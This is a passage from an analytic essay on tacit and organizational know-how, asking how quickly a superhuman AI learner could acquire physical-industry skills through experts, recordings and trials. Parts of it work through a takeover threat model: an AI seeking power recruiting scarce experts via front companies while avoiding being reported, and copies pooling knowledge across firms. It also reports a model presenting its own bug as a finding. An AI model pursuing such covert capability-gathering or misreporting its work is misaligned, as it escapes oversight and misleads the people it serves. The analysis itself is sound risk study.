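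Cheng still defends a strong version of the claim about rules. He argues that if readable rules could describe everything a language model does, they would amount to an expert system, and expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such rules exist. But the expert systems that failed were the ones people had time to write, and their failure does not show that a vastly longer set of rules would fail too. The delay does not depend on who is right, because in either case a machine that can practise needs sensors, something to practise on and a way to tell success from failure. Whether robots can do much of that practice in simulation is a separate question.

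### Collective knowledge: traffic, language and membership

A cyclist with perfect balance still has to know when drivers will give way and what counts as pushing in, and both vary by country. Collins and Thorne illustrate this difference between physical skill and social judgment by comparing a salute with a greeting. Anyone who repeats the arm movement of a salute has saluted, but a greeting has to change with the company, because the same words and gestures may seem hostile, mad or funny elsewhere. Bakers need both skill and judgment. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins accepts that machines can do a great deal of a master baker's work, but denies that they can judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable.

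People learn such things by living among others, which Collins calls socialization. He thinks nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may one day explain it. On this view a machine would have to be socialized too, and there has been no way to do that.

Progress in AI has since weakened two of his standard examples. The 2010 book gives language as a case of collective knowledge, and language models now write fluently. It also argued, according to Lowney, that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, which driverless cars now do. Lowney does not think this makes Collins or Dreyfus wrong about the importance of the skills they described. He thinks their mistake was to treat whatever machines could not yet do as evidence of something irreducible, which forces them to narrow their claims each time machines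 improve. He agrees that computers cannot yet do everything that people do with collective knowledge.

Self-driving cars may manage city driving because it needs less social understanding than Collins supposed, because recorded driving contains enough of that understanding, or because a cautious car avoids many of the situations that call for it. Each explanation is a reason not to treat the label "collective" as proof that a machine cannot do a job. But the cars have taken two decades to develop, so they are not evidence that a machine acquires this kind of competence quickly.

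Collins has changed his argument in response to language models. In 2024 he wrote that they come closer to being socialized than any earlier AI, but through the internet rather than through human societies. A child learns first from a small family that calls the same things by the same names, then at school and later at work. A language model in effect starts partway through school and is exposed to everybody's opinions at once. Collins suggests that a machine might have to be brought up in a family, as researchers once tried with the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky. It would need to understand speech and recognize objects, abilities that he says "no longer seem beyond the reach of future technology".

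Collins finds a better example among specialists. He asked a few physicists who study gravitational waves whether they would follow up a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent called it professionally done. They ignored it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's writers mostly cited one another, and the paper looked to them like a typical crank attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne say that physicists pick up this sort of judgement largely by talking in small groups, and that language models take no part in these conversations. *More problems of large language models* (2026) lists thirteen kinds of failure and likewise attributes them mainly to the models' sources of information.

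This is mostly an argument about access. Collins and Thorne themselves say that a machine placed among the physicists could pick up some of their understanding, though it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. A firm can let an AI system listen to its meetings. An AI acting in secret would have a harder time, for the reason Lee gave about strangers who ask odd questions.

Collins and Thorne also ran a small experiment in April 2025 with the Monty Hall game. A contestant picks one of three boxes, one holding a car and the others goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. They set the game after an apocalypse. All 20 language models they tried recommended switching, while all ten people whose answers they counted raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the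 goat.

I would not rely much on this. The models date from spring 2025, and the question never states what the contestant wants. The people had just heard the usual solution explained, so they may have looked for a catch, and Collins and Thorne discarded four other replies. Collins and Thorne also predict that models will soon answer as people do, because the puzzle will be in print by then. If so, later success on this puzzle would not count against their argument, and only puzzles that are new to each generation of models could settle the matter.

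A much larger study suggests that records can supply part of what Collins expects from membership. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts, including jokes, news stories, scientific papers and computer code. They compared models that relied on programs and written criteria with models that also learned directly from the texts and judgements. The models that also learned directly predicted people's preferences better in every field. Written criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85 per cent in humour, creative writing and peer review. The gap between the two kinds of model tended to widen as more people took part in a judgement, which fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge.

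Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge, and predicting a group's verdict is easier than acting acceptably within the group. Their method also needs a large record of past verdicts, which websites keep but a workshop may not have. For an AI seeking power, collective tacit knowledge probably matters more for managing the people around a machine tool than for running the tool.

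### Sorting a piece of know-how

Most jobs mix all three kinds, so it is best to break a job into parts and ask these questions about each part.

1. Can anybody do it now? If not, the know-how is undiscovered rather than tacit, and getting it means research.
2. Would a competent newcomer succeed soon after hearing one more fact or inspecting a working example? Then the missing part is relational, and the machine needs an informant, a better document or a look at the equipment.
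3. Does the newcomer need practice, even though the same movements would give the right result anywhere on the same material? Then it is somatic, and the machine needs suitable sensors and equipment, and trials.
4. Does the right action depend on what the people present expect or will accept? Then it is collective, and the machine needs time among them or a good record of their judgements.

If no single person can do the whole of it, the know-how may belong to an organization, which raises further problems.

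A hypothetical chemical plant operator who "has a feel" for the reactor could have three kinds of tacit knowledge. He opens one valve early because he knows its gauge reads low. This knowledge is relational, and he would have shared it if anyone had asked. His ability to hear when a pump is about to fail is somatic, and took him years of listening to develop. His knowledge of when customers will accept an off-colour batch and when they would rather wait for a better one is collective.

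The usual error is to call all of this somatic, because the word "feel" suggests the body. Collins notes that the different kinds of tacit knowledge seem alike to the person learning them. Relational knowledge also seems to require time with someone who has it, so the laser builders' trouble with a lead could easily be mistaken for a lack of craft. The error can make a forecast too long or too short. A forecaster who thinks the valve is a matter of feel may allow years of practice for something that one question would settle. If he thinks the same of the off-colour batch, he may expect better sensors to solve the problem, but a sensor can't show whether customers will accept the colour it measures.

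## Know-how that only a whole organization holds

An organizational routine is a repeated pattern of work that several people carry out together and none of them knows in full. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a theory of the firm around routines in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, organizations "remember by doing", meaning that a firm keeps most of its working knowledge by using it and may lose a skill it stops practising even if all its files survive.

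Each member of an organization knows their own tasks and the cues for starting them, but the cues often come from other people or from equipment. Suppose the press operator in a small print works starts a new job when the trolley comes back empty from the guillotine operator. Both know their own machines, but neither has ever thought of the trolley as a signal. Its size limits how far the press can get ahead of the guillotine, so if a new manager buys a bigger one, paper piles up waiting to be cut and nobody understands why.

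Nelson and Winter also described routines as truces. People in a firm have conflicting interests, and over time they settle how much work and interference each will put up with. The print works' mechanics may have the right to stop the press any day, but by custom they wait until Friday, and in return the operators don't complain when the stop runs late. A manual would include only the mechanics' right to stop the press. An outsider who moved the stop to Tuesday for good technical reasons might restart an old quarrel.

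Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) note that the book also calls routines the genetic material of organizations, because they persist as staff change. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, routines ultimately reside in what individuals know. But one person's part may be useless unless the others do theirs at the right moment and in the usual place.

### Cards, radios and heart operations

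Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, produced small routines in a laboratory. Two players used six cards, the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Each player held one card that the partner could not see, and the other four lay on the table, two of them face down. The pair had to get the two of hearts onto a target space by swapping cards, without talking. One player could put a card there only if it matched the colour of the card it replaced, and the other only if it matched the number. Egidi (1995), who replicated the experiment in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, explains that each player therefore had to discover his own sub-goals and fit his actions to his partner's.

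If the four of clubs is on the target, the pair can finish in two ways. The colour player can replace it with the two of clubs, and the number player can then put down the two of hearts. Or the number player can start with the four of hearts, and the colour player can finish with the two of hearts. Pairs became faster and more reliable as they settled into a sequence, but they sometimes kept to it even when the cards allowed a shorter one. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that each player stored their own part of the habit in procedural memory, the largely automatic memory for how to do things, which is hard to put into words.

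The game shows that two people can form a joint habit without either having a description of it, and that the habit can be a bad one. A learner that copied a routine exactly would copy its mistakes too. But the game is small enough that anyone could write out a complete strategy for it, so it cannot show how long a factory's routines take to learn.

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995), Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote trained students, either alone or in groups of three, to assemble a transistor radio. A week later, the students who had trained together built a radio in the same groups, while those who had trained alone built one in new groups of three. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes, though they were no faster. Videotapes suggested that their members had learned who was good at what,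 and divided up the work accordingly.

Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky (2000) later trained people separately and gave them written information about one another's skills. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together. The knowledge that had seemed to belong to the group could be written on a sheet of paper, although the experimenters had to test each person first.

In *Disrupted Routines* (2001), Amy Edmondson, Richard Bohmer and Gary Pisano studied 16 hospitals that were introducing a new heart operation. In the conventional operation, the surgeon opens the chest, sees the heart directly and clamps the main artery. In the new one, the surgeon works through a small cut between the ribs, and a balloon inside the artery replaces the clamp. The surgeon can't see the balloon, so colleagues have to watch it by ultrasound and say if it moves. Nurses and technicians who were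 used to waiting for orders had to learn to speak up.

All 16 hospitals had excellent heart surgery departments, but some adopted the operation widely while others made little use of it. A companion paper, *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning* (2001), analysed the duration of 660 of the operations, an average of about 41 operations per hospital. Teams became faster with practice, but at very different rates. One of the slower teams had a surgeon who had already performed the operation dozens of times elsewhere. A less experienced surgeon led one of the fastest teams. He kept the same people together for the early cases and encouraged them to suggest changes.

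The researchers did not randomly assign hospitals to different methods, so they could not prove that teamwork caused the faster learning, but differences in the surgeons' experience do not explain the result well. Skilled people who already worked together still needed dozens of operations to settle into a new routine. A hospital that performed one operation a week would have needed most of a year to complete 41.

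### What documents and interviews would leave out

A superhuman learner that read every document in a firm and questioned every employee would get the formal rules, the layout, the equipment manuals and each person's account of his own job. It could also compare these accounts, which few managers have time to do. The press operator might never volunteer that he waits for the trolley, but he could probably say so if asked what he was doing just before he started a job. Much of an organization's joint know-how may be relational knowledge scattered among its members, which a patient interviewer could collect in days.

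Interviews would not reveal connections that nobody has noticed. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), a keynote talk to software engineers, describes software that measures wafers in a semiconductor plant. When the developer changed some data that his component collected for its own internal use, users elsewhere complained because they had come to depend on it. He could not have told an interviewer about their dependence beforehand, because he did not know of it, and the users could have done so only if the interviewer had thought to ask them.

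Shaw also visited a chemical company that had just brought data from all over its plant into a central control room, and found that this gave it less control than expected. Experienced operators had been catching problems early by noticing a new smell or a change of sound as they walked through the plant, and in the control room they no longer took that walk. Recognizing the smell is a personal skill, but it had protected the plant only because the operators' daily work took them past the right equipment. A learner might catch some of these problems with microphones and chemical sensors, if it knew where to put them.

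Some know-how does not exist until the work begins, so no earlier archive could contain it. Piore's *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate* draws on his career of factory visits. The engineers who designed new equipment, or the vendors who sold it, worked out how to run it on the spot with the plant's own mechanics. Piore had expected a blueprint to come with the equipment. Operators gradually took over the machine and came to understand it differently from the engineers. They had trouble explaining what they did, and often altered the machine.

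The learner would therefore have to watch the work as well, and it can't watch events faster than they happen. If a pump fails four times a year, even a learner that observed the plant perfectly for a month would probably not see the crew deal with a failure. More copies of the learner at the same plant would not help, though copies at similar plants might. The learner could also cause a failure on purpose, if the owner would accept the lost production.

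### AI systems as new employees

Epoch AI, a group that researches progress in AI, has tested how well AI models can do its own work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received its own workspace and about the same context as a new employee, but had only one attempt at each task and no human help. The two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees in the November round either, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

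Some of the October failures look like a lack of knowledge specific to Epoch. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers drew a simple one. Other failures had nothing to do with Epoch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing, then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. Any careful researcher would have caught the error. We therefore cannot tell from the scores how much of the shortfall came from know-how that Epoch's staff hold jointly.

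They also measure first attempts without feedback, whereas a human newcomer would show a draft to a colleague, hear that it was too busy, and do better the next time. Epoch has already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, so at least that part of the work did not require years at the organization.

Evidence from laboratories is thinner. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on scientific work, in fields from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour. The interviewees said that AI could not match human tacit knowledge, that the consequences of mistakes would be too serious, and that AI tools were hard to use in places such as clean rooms. These opinions were mostly about chatbots, and several interviewees used AI only sporadically. Much of the skill they described, such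 as handling a fuel capsule by feel, is also somatic and belongs to one person. But when they were asked to imagine an ideal assistant, one idea was a system to organize the whole laboratory's knowledge. Whoever wanted that presumably thought at least some of this knowledge could be recorded.

### Copies with routines of their own

A superhuman learner might not need the human routines. If it ran a plant with its own copies and robots, it could divide up the work from scratch. Identical copies would already know what the others could do, so they would not need Moreland and Myaskovsky's sheet of paper. They could also exchange messages constantly, which the card players could not do. They would need fewer truces if they had no rival interests, though copies with different assignments might still compete for the same machine. Axiom's dozens of agents rewrote the group theory proof without first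 rebuilding the community of specialists behind it, although they had that community's papers and human direction.

Today's models may be poor at developing such routines through practice. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) described a test in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch saw little evidence that they learned from experience. This result is a reason to doubt that present systems could organize a factory well by trial and error, but a superhuman learner would by definition be better at learning that way.

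Even if the copies coordinated perfectly with each other, they would still have to deal with everyone else. A supplier has its own delivery schedule and its own standards for accepting orders. A regulator may have to approve a process change before the plant can use it. The machines have quirks that their makers did not record, and outsiders may depend on something the plant considers private, as with the wafer software. Suppose the copies can redesign their schedule a hundred times a day but can test whether the supplier can keep to it only once a week, when a delivery is due. If they need six deliveries to get the schedule right, the work will take six weeks, however fast they plan.

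They would not have to perfect the arrangement before using it. Piore cites the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where productivity rose by about 2 per cent a year for 15 years, or about 35 per cent in total, without new investment. Workers were still finding better ways to run the plant after more than a decade, but it produced iron all along. A firm in a competitive market might need those gains to survive. An AI that wanted output for its own purposes could often accept a plant that ran a third below its potential, so long as the flaws did not stop production or ruin the product.

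How much of an organization's know-how the learner must acquire therefore depends on how it enters the business. It doesn't need to learn a working firm's routines if it only orders goods from the firm, and if it builds its own plant, it has to fit only the outside world. Replacing employees one at a time in an existing plant may be slowest, because each replacement has to fit the routines of the people who remain, much as the surgical teams had to change habits that had served them well.

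### Testing whether know-how is joint

Even if nobody understands the whole of an operation, its know-how may not be joint in a way that would hold back a learner. Nobody knows every part number in an airliner, but the catalogue lists them all. A better test of whether it is joint in that way is to change one thing at a time and see whether the work suffers.

A manager could first test for shared know-how by swapping one member of a crew with an equally skilled person from another crew that does the same job. If the work gets worse and then recovers as the crew gets used to the newcomer, some of the know-how lay in how the members worked together. If the newcomer were less skilled, the test would only show that. People who change employers often perform worse for a time too, but the cause is harder to identify because they change equipment and customers as well as colleagues.

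The manager could repeat the exchange, this time giving everyone a page listing who is best at what and which signals each person waits for. If the work no longer suffers, the know-how was joint but easy to write down, as with the radios. If it still suffers, the crew probably relies on timing or habits that its members cannot describe, and a learner would have to practise with the crew or replace the whole arrangement.

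A manager can test whether some know-how lies in the surroundings by moving an entire crew to another site with the same model of equipment. If a crew that works well together does worse there, the cause is probably the layout, the individual machines or the neighbouring departments. In each test, the manager should also record how long the work takes to recover, because that time directly measures how long people need to rebuild what the change removed.

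## What comes with hired experts and recorded work

A superhuman learner could get some of the missing know-how by hiring people who already have it, or by recording them at work and training on the recordings, instead of rebuilding it all through its own trials. How much hiring helps depends on how well experts perform away from their old colleagues and equipment. Recording helps only to the extent that a camera or transcript can capture their skill.

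### Analysts and surgeons

For *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. An analyst counted as a star if the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked them among the best in an industry, based on the votes of the money managers who used the analysts' reports. Analysts are a good test because little changes except their employer when they switch banks. Most stay in New York, cover the same industry and write for the same customers. Even so, 46 per cent did poorly in the year after a move. Performance fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered five years later.

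The fall was steepest for analysts who moved alone or went to a weaker bank. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a more technical account of the research, reports no significant decline among those who brought team members or joined a stronger bank. Those who moved between equally strong banks did worse for only two years.

Some of the loss had little to do with skill. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information from a company, which his old assistant would have done in under an hour. Resentful colleagues also withheld information from highly paid newcomers. An employer with good data and no jealous staff could avoid much of this. The ranking is also an imperfect measure. Clients may vote partly for a bank's reputation, and banks tend to hire analysts at their peak, when their ranking is likely to fall next.

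Heart surgeons allow a closer comparison, because many operate at several hospitals in the same months. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) analysed 38,577 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania. The more operations a surgeon had recently done at a hospital, the lower his patients' death rate there. Operations he had done elsewhere made no significant difference. He had the same training and manual skill at every hospital, so part of what he gained from practice must have been familiarity with a particular hospital's staff and equipment.

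A surgeon still brings useful knowledge to a new hospital. Huckman and Pisano measured how much extra practice helped surgeons who were already fully trained. *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, a study of 71 heart surgeons over the ten years after a new procedure was introduced, reports that experience with that exact procedure was more specific to one hospital than experience with related procedures. An employer who hires a surgeon will probably get most of his general skill, but his last improvements in a particular operation depend more on where he made them.

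### Slater, Zippe and the émigré chemists

In the 1780s Britain forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate and banned the export of spinning machinery. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill from the age of fourteen, left for America in 1789 without any drawings. In Rhode Island the merchant Moses Brown had bought local copies of English spinning machines and could not get them to work properly. Slater reached him in January 1790, rejected most of the machines, and had water-powered ones of the English type spinning by December. He still had failures, such as one described in George White's *Memoir of Samuel Slater* (1836), in which cotton balled up on the carding machine, which combs the fibres, until Slater and a local craftsman realized that its wire teeth were at the wrong angle.

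Gernot Zippe, the Austrian who brought the Soviet centrifuge to Virginia, also worked from memory, and reproduced the machine within two years. Iraqi scientists later used the specifications in his 1960 report, according to *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007). An expert who can write down his know-how may therefore have to be hired only once. But some builders still wanted a person as well as the papers. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers on it, but when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked.

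A newcomer without one informed colleague can lose equipment and time, as Iranian engineers did with their centrifuges. Carrigan describes how the machines kept going out of balance and disintegrating, for no reason the engineers could see. The technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and the traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a machine spinning more than 60,000 times a minute. The engineers eventually worked this out themselves, after losing several centrifuges and probably some weeks, but anyone who had assembled centrifuges before could have told them to wear gloves.

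Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger measured the effect of experts on a whole industry in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014). They compared American patents in the fields of chemists who had fled Nazi Germany for the United States with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so the economists also used the fields of all the chemists whom the Nazis had dismissed, wherever they went, and again found a large increase. Most of the increase came from researchers new to these fields, while the Americans already working in them did not become more productive. Newcomers take years to train, so the study is better evidence of how much experts can pass on than of how quickly they can do so.

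### Why some experts transfer better than others

Groysberg and colleagues compared each analyst with himself in his old job, whereas Slater's reputation rests on comparing Rhode Island before and after he arrived. An analyst could perform a fifth worse than before and still be better than anyone his new bank had. Nobody in Rhode Island needed Slater's yarn to match the best in Derbyshire. A superhuman learner that lacked a skill would be in Brown's position, and would mostly care whether the expert could get the process working at all.

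Slater also knew a whole mill, while the British veterans of Los Alamos had each seen only part of the work. Rhode Island had ironworkers who could make what Slater described, and Zippe had a university workshop. The analysts had to work without databases and assistants. The surgeons were refining an operation that every hospital already performed well, and most of what they had left to learn was specific to each hospital. One expert can apparently do a great deal when the process is new to the place, he has seen all of it, and ordinary workshops can make the parts. Hiring him helps less if the know-how is spread over many people or the work needs equipment that nobody will sell.

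China's attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is a current test. These machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), former ASML engineers built a prototype in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen and completed it in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. Two people familiar with the project said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the engineers. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

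A recruitment drive that began in 2019 brought in the engineers, and the team had a prototype about six years later. Nobody knows how long a team without those engineers would have needed. The team also had parts salvaged from older ASML machines and knew that such a machine could work, which ASML did not know when it began.

They could not bring the know-how of ASML's suppliers. The German firm Carl Zeiss takes months to make each mirror, and the prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because the Chinese researchers cannot get comparable optics. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, count 5,100 ASML suppliers and more than 100,000 components in each machine. Even in deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the previous generation, China's leading machine uses Zeiss lenses made for ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on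 German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

By August 2026 the EUV prototype had produced no chips. Chinese toolmakers were aiming to build only five machines a year even of the older DUV type, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told journalists in September that China was still developing EUV equipment and relied on DUV for now, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). In October a Shanghai start-up showed an EUV light source and promised to commercialize it in three to five years. But its power is far below what a factory needs, and specialists interviewed by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. Low and colleagues would start any forecast of commercial-scale production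 from the late 2030s.

These dates refer to different achievements, so a prototype could make a few chips in 2030 even if commercial production came in 2038. For an AI that needed only a few chips, the earlier date is the one that would matter. Still, the case suggests that hiring experts saves the most time at the start. The ASML veterans helped China get to a working light source fairly quickly, and the years since have gone largely to optics and other parts that the veterans had never made.

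### Training on recorded work

The Shenzhen project also uses a camera at each desk to film about 100 recent graduates as they take apart and reassemble lithography parts. The graduates earn a bonus when they reassemble a part successfully.

The best measurement of what a machine can learn from records of skilled work comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a software company. An AI tool read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats, each labeled with its outcome and whether one of the company's best agents had handled it. The company gave agents the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

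Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The gain was around 30 per cent for the least skilled and experienced, while the best agents got only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents two months into the job did as well with the tool as agents with more than six months' experience without it. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement, so they had evidently learned from its suggestions. Their writing also came to resemble that of the best agents.

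So the tool had learned things good agents did that the company's training had failed to teach, and it saved newcomers about four months. It used a language model from around 2020, far weaker than today's. But customer support by chat suits this method unusually well. Almost everything the agent sees and does is in the text, the company keeps all of it, and software can roughly identify which conversations ended well. The tool was also least useful to the agents whose work it had learned from, so the study does not show that records alone can take a learner beyond the best people.

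AI companies now pay for records that would not otherwise exist. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI models, said in October 2025 that it was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour. That buys about 17,600 hours of expert work a day, or almost nine working years. *Bloomberg* reported the same month that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to build financial models and write tasks for its systems. Experts in this market typically set a problem, solve it, and list what a good answer must contain. They have to work out their own criteria to write the list, so the job draws out relational knowledge that they might never have thought to mention.

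Companies record manual work with cameras. In November 2025 the start-up Build AI released Egocentric-10K, 10,000 hours of video from cameras on the heads of 2,153 factory workers. The *Los Angeles Times* described young people in the Indian town of Karur folding towels for hours with cameras strapped to their foreheads so that robots could learn the movements. A robot can learn something from such video. Nvidia researchers reported in *EgoScale* (2026) that they had trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video and then adapted it to a robot with a many-jointed hand. Average success on its tasks was 54 per cent higher than for the same system without the video, and the model's errors in predicting hand movements fell steadily as the researchers added video.

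### What recordings miss

A head camera shows how far a mechanic turned a spanner, but not how hard he had to push, or the slight give that made him stop. Gloves with pressure sensors could record some of this, if workers would wear them all day. Video also doesn't show what the mechanic considered and rejected. If he glances at a gauge and does nothing, a viewer can't tell whether he was checking for something or just looking up.

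Experts also make few mistakes, so their recorded work has few examples of how to recover from one. Suppose a robot that copies an expert goes wrong on one step in a thousand, and the job has 100 steps. If it recovers at once each time, it averages 0.1 wrong steps per job. But a slip may leave the part at an angle that never appeared in the expert's videos, so the robot has nothing to copy and gets every later step wrong too. If every slip does this, the average rises to about five wrong steps per job. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the harm from small errors can grow with the square of the length of the task.

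With Geoffrey Gordon, they later proposed a remedy in which the learner attempts the task, the expert says what he would have done in each situation the learner gets into, and the learner trains on those answers as well. This works, but it needs the expert's time during the learner's trials. For a long and delicate job, a library of old videos would therefore replace only some of the expert's help. A learner practising alone could also discover how to recover, but it would need more trials.

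A buyer of recordings also gets only what someone was willing to film. A towel factory may let cameras in, but ASML is unlikely to, and it restricts information about EUV even among its own employees. Most recordings on sale therefore show skills that are already common. An AI could learn from them many of the ordinary crafts that the builders of the first atomic bomb took for granted, but little of the know-how that only a few firms have.

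### Paying and persuading

Lee expected a company to tell its employees to stop answering once a stranger's odd questions attracted notice. But the market for expert data suggests that many people will answer odd questions all day if a legitimate-looking firm pays them, often without knowing whose model they are training. An AI learning accountancy, welding or ordinary chemistry could probably buy as much instruction as it needed even if most experts refused, because thousands of people have those skills.

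Refusals matter much more when a process needs several skills that few people have. Suppose a product depends on ten specialities, five people in the world know each one, and each person has a one-in-five chance of accepting an offer. The chance of hiring someone for any one speciality is 67 per cent, but the chance of filling all ten is about 2 per cent. If twenty people knew each speciality, the chance of filling all ten would be 89 per cent. Higher salaries would improve the odds, and so would a second way to make the product that needed different specialities.

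Recruiting also makes secrecy harder. In the example with twenty people per speciality, the AI would have to make about fifty offers to fill the ten posts. If one in fifty recipients told the authorities, there would be a 62 per cent chance that at least one would do so. The real chance would depend on how suspicious the offers looked, and offers from a front company with a plausible product might not arouse any suspicion.

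Noticing such an effort may not be enough to stop it, either. Huawei's recruiters had approached ASML employees since at least 2020, and Dutch intelligence had publicly warned about Chinese recruitment, but the prototype was finished before Reuters revealed it. The project gave its engineers false names and kept its teams apart. ASML also won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he then declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing. However, the Chinese government supported both him and the Shenzhen project, and an AI without a state's support would have less protection from courts and police.

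Money alone has sometimes achieved surprisingly little. After 1991 Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would go to work for states seeking the bomb. Carrigan found that no mass departure took place, even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan presumably needed such people. Western schemes to find the scientists other work had also made slow progress, so they don't explain why the scientists stayed. Successful nuclear states had almost never relied on foreign recruits for important work. They sent their own scientists to train in foreign laboratories and then brought them home. Five laboratory heads in South Africa, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

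An AI could do something similar by getting hired. If a firm used it to run a production line, it could learn, with permission, from the firm's experts on the firm's own equipment. The experts would not have to leave their resources behind, as the analysts did, and the AI would not have to make suspicious offers to recruit them. Copies in many firms could pool what they learned, unless the firms or the developer prevented it. But this approach would work only in industries that already used AI, and the AI could learn no faster than the line ran.

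Hired people also work at human speed. Slater knew exactly what he wanted built, and it still took most of a year. If a learner needs 1,000 hours with the only person who knows a process, that takes 25 weeks at forty hours a week, even if a thousand copies of the learner are asking questions. If ten people each know the whole process, the learner could divide its questions among them and finish in two and a half weeks. A better learner would also need fewer hours, because it would ask better questions and remember every answer. For common skills, learning from experts might take days or weeks. It could take months where only a few people have the know-how, and years where, as with Zeiss's mirrors, those people will not come and the learner must work it out by experiment.

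## How many physical trials a better learner needs

If the people who know a process will not come and nobody has recorded their work, a learner has to find out by trying. Its sample efficiency is how few trials or examples it needs to reach a given level of skill, which is different from how fast it thinks. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017, outplayed the best humans within days. It learned much faster than people do but needed far more games. In three days of training it played 4.9 million games against itself, which would take more than 13,000 years at one game a day.

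A factory batch that takes a day still takes a day if the learner thinks a thousand times faster, but a learner that needs half as many batches waits half as long.

### What an ideal reasoner could extract

Yudkowsky's remark about the falling apple comes from his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars start to brighten and dim, one each second, and people read the changes as bits. The message stops after about seven weeks and 4.2 million bits. It seems to be a picture of another universe, and the next picture arrives ten years later. Scientists spend the decades between pictures working out what physics could have produced them. They run no experiments in that universe, yet the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

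Yudkowsky's story is meant to show that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. It illustrates this claim but is not evidence for it, because Yudkowsky chose a universe whose physics shows up in its pictures. He also states the theoretical limits. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Repeated information adds nothing, and a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

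A computational physicist's 2023 reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, relies on the same limits. After twenty frames of a falling apple, the twenty-first adds almost no information. The gravitational pull between two apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze, so webcam videos could never isolate it. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the 1790s with a 160-kilogram ball, a purpose-built balance and a cage to keep out the wind. One reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that general relativity might seem as simple as Newton's theory to a superintelligence, which would consider both until an observation distinguished them. That may be right, but an engineer still needs that observation. The physicist accepts that an AI given the same experiments would have worked out the laws of physics much faster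 than people did.

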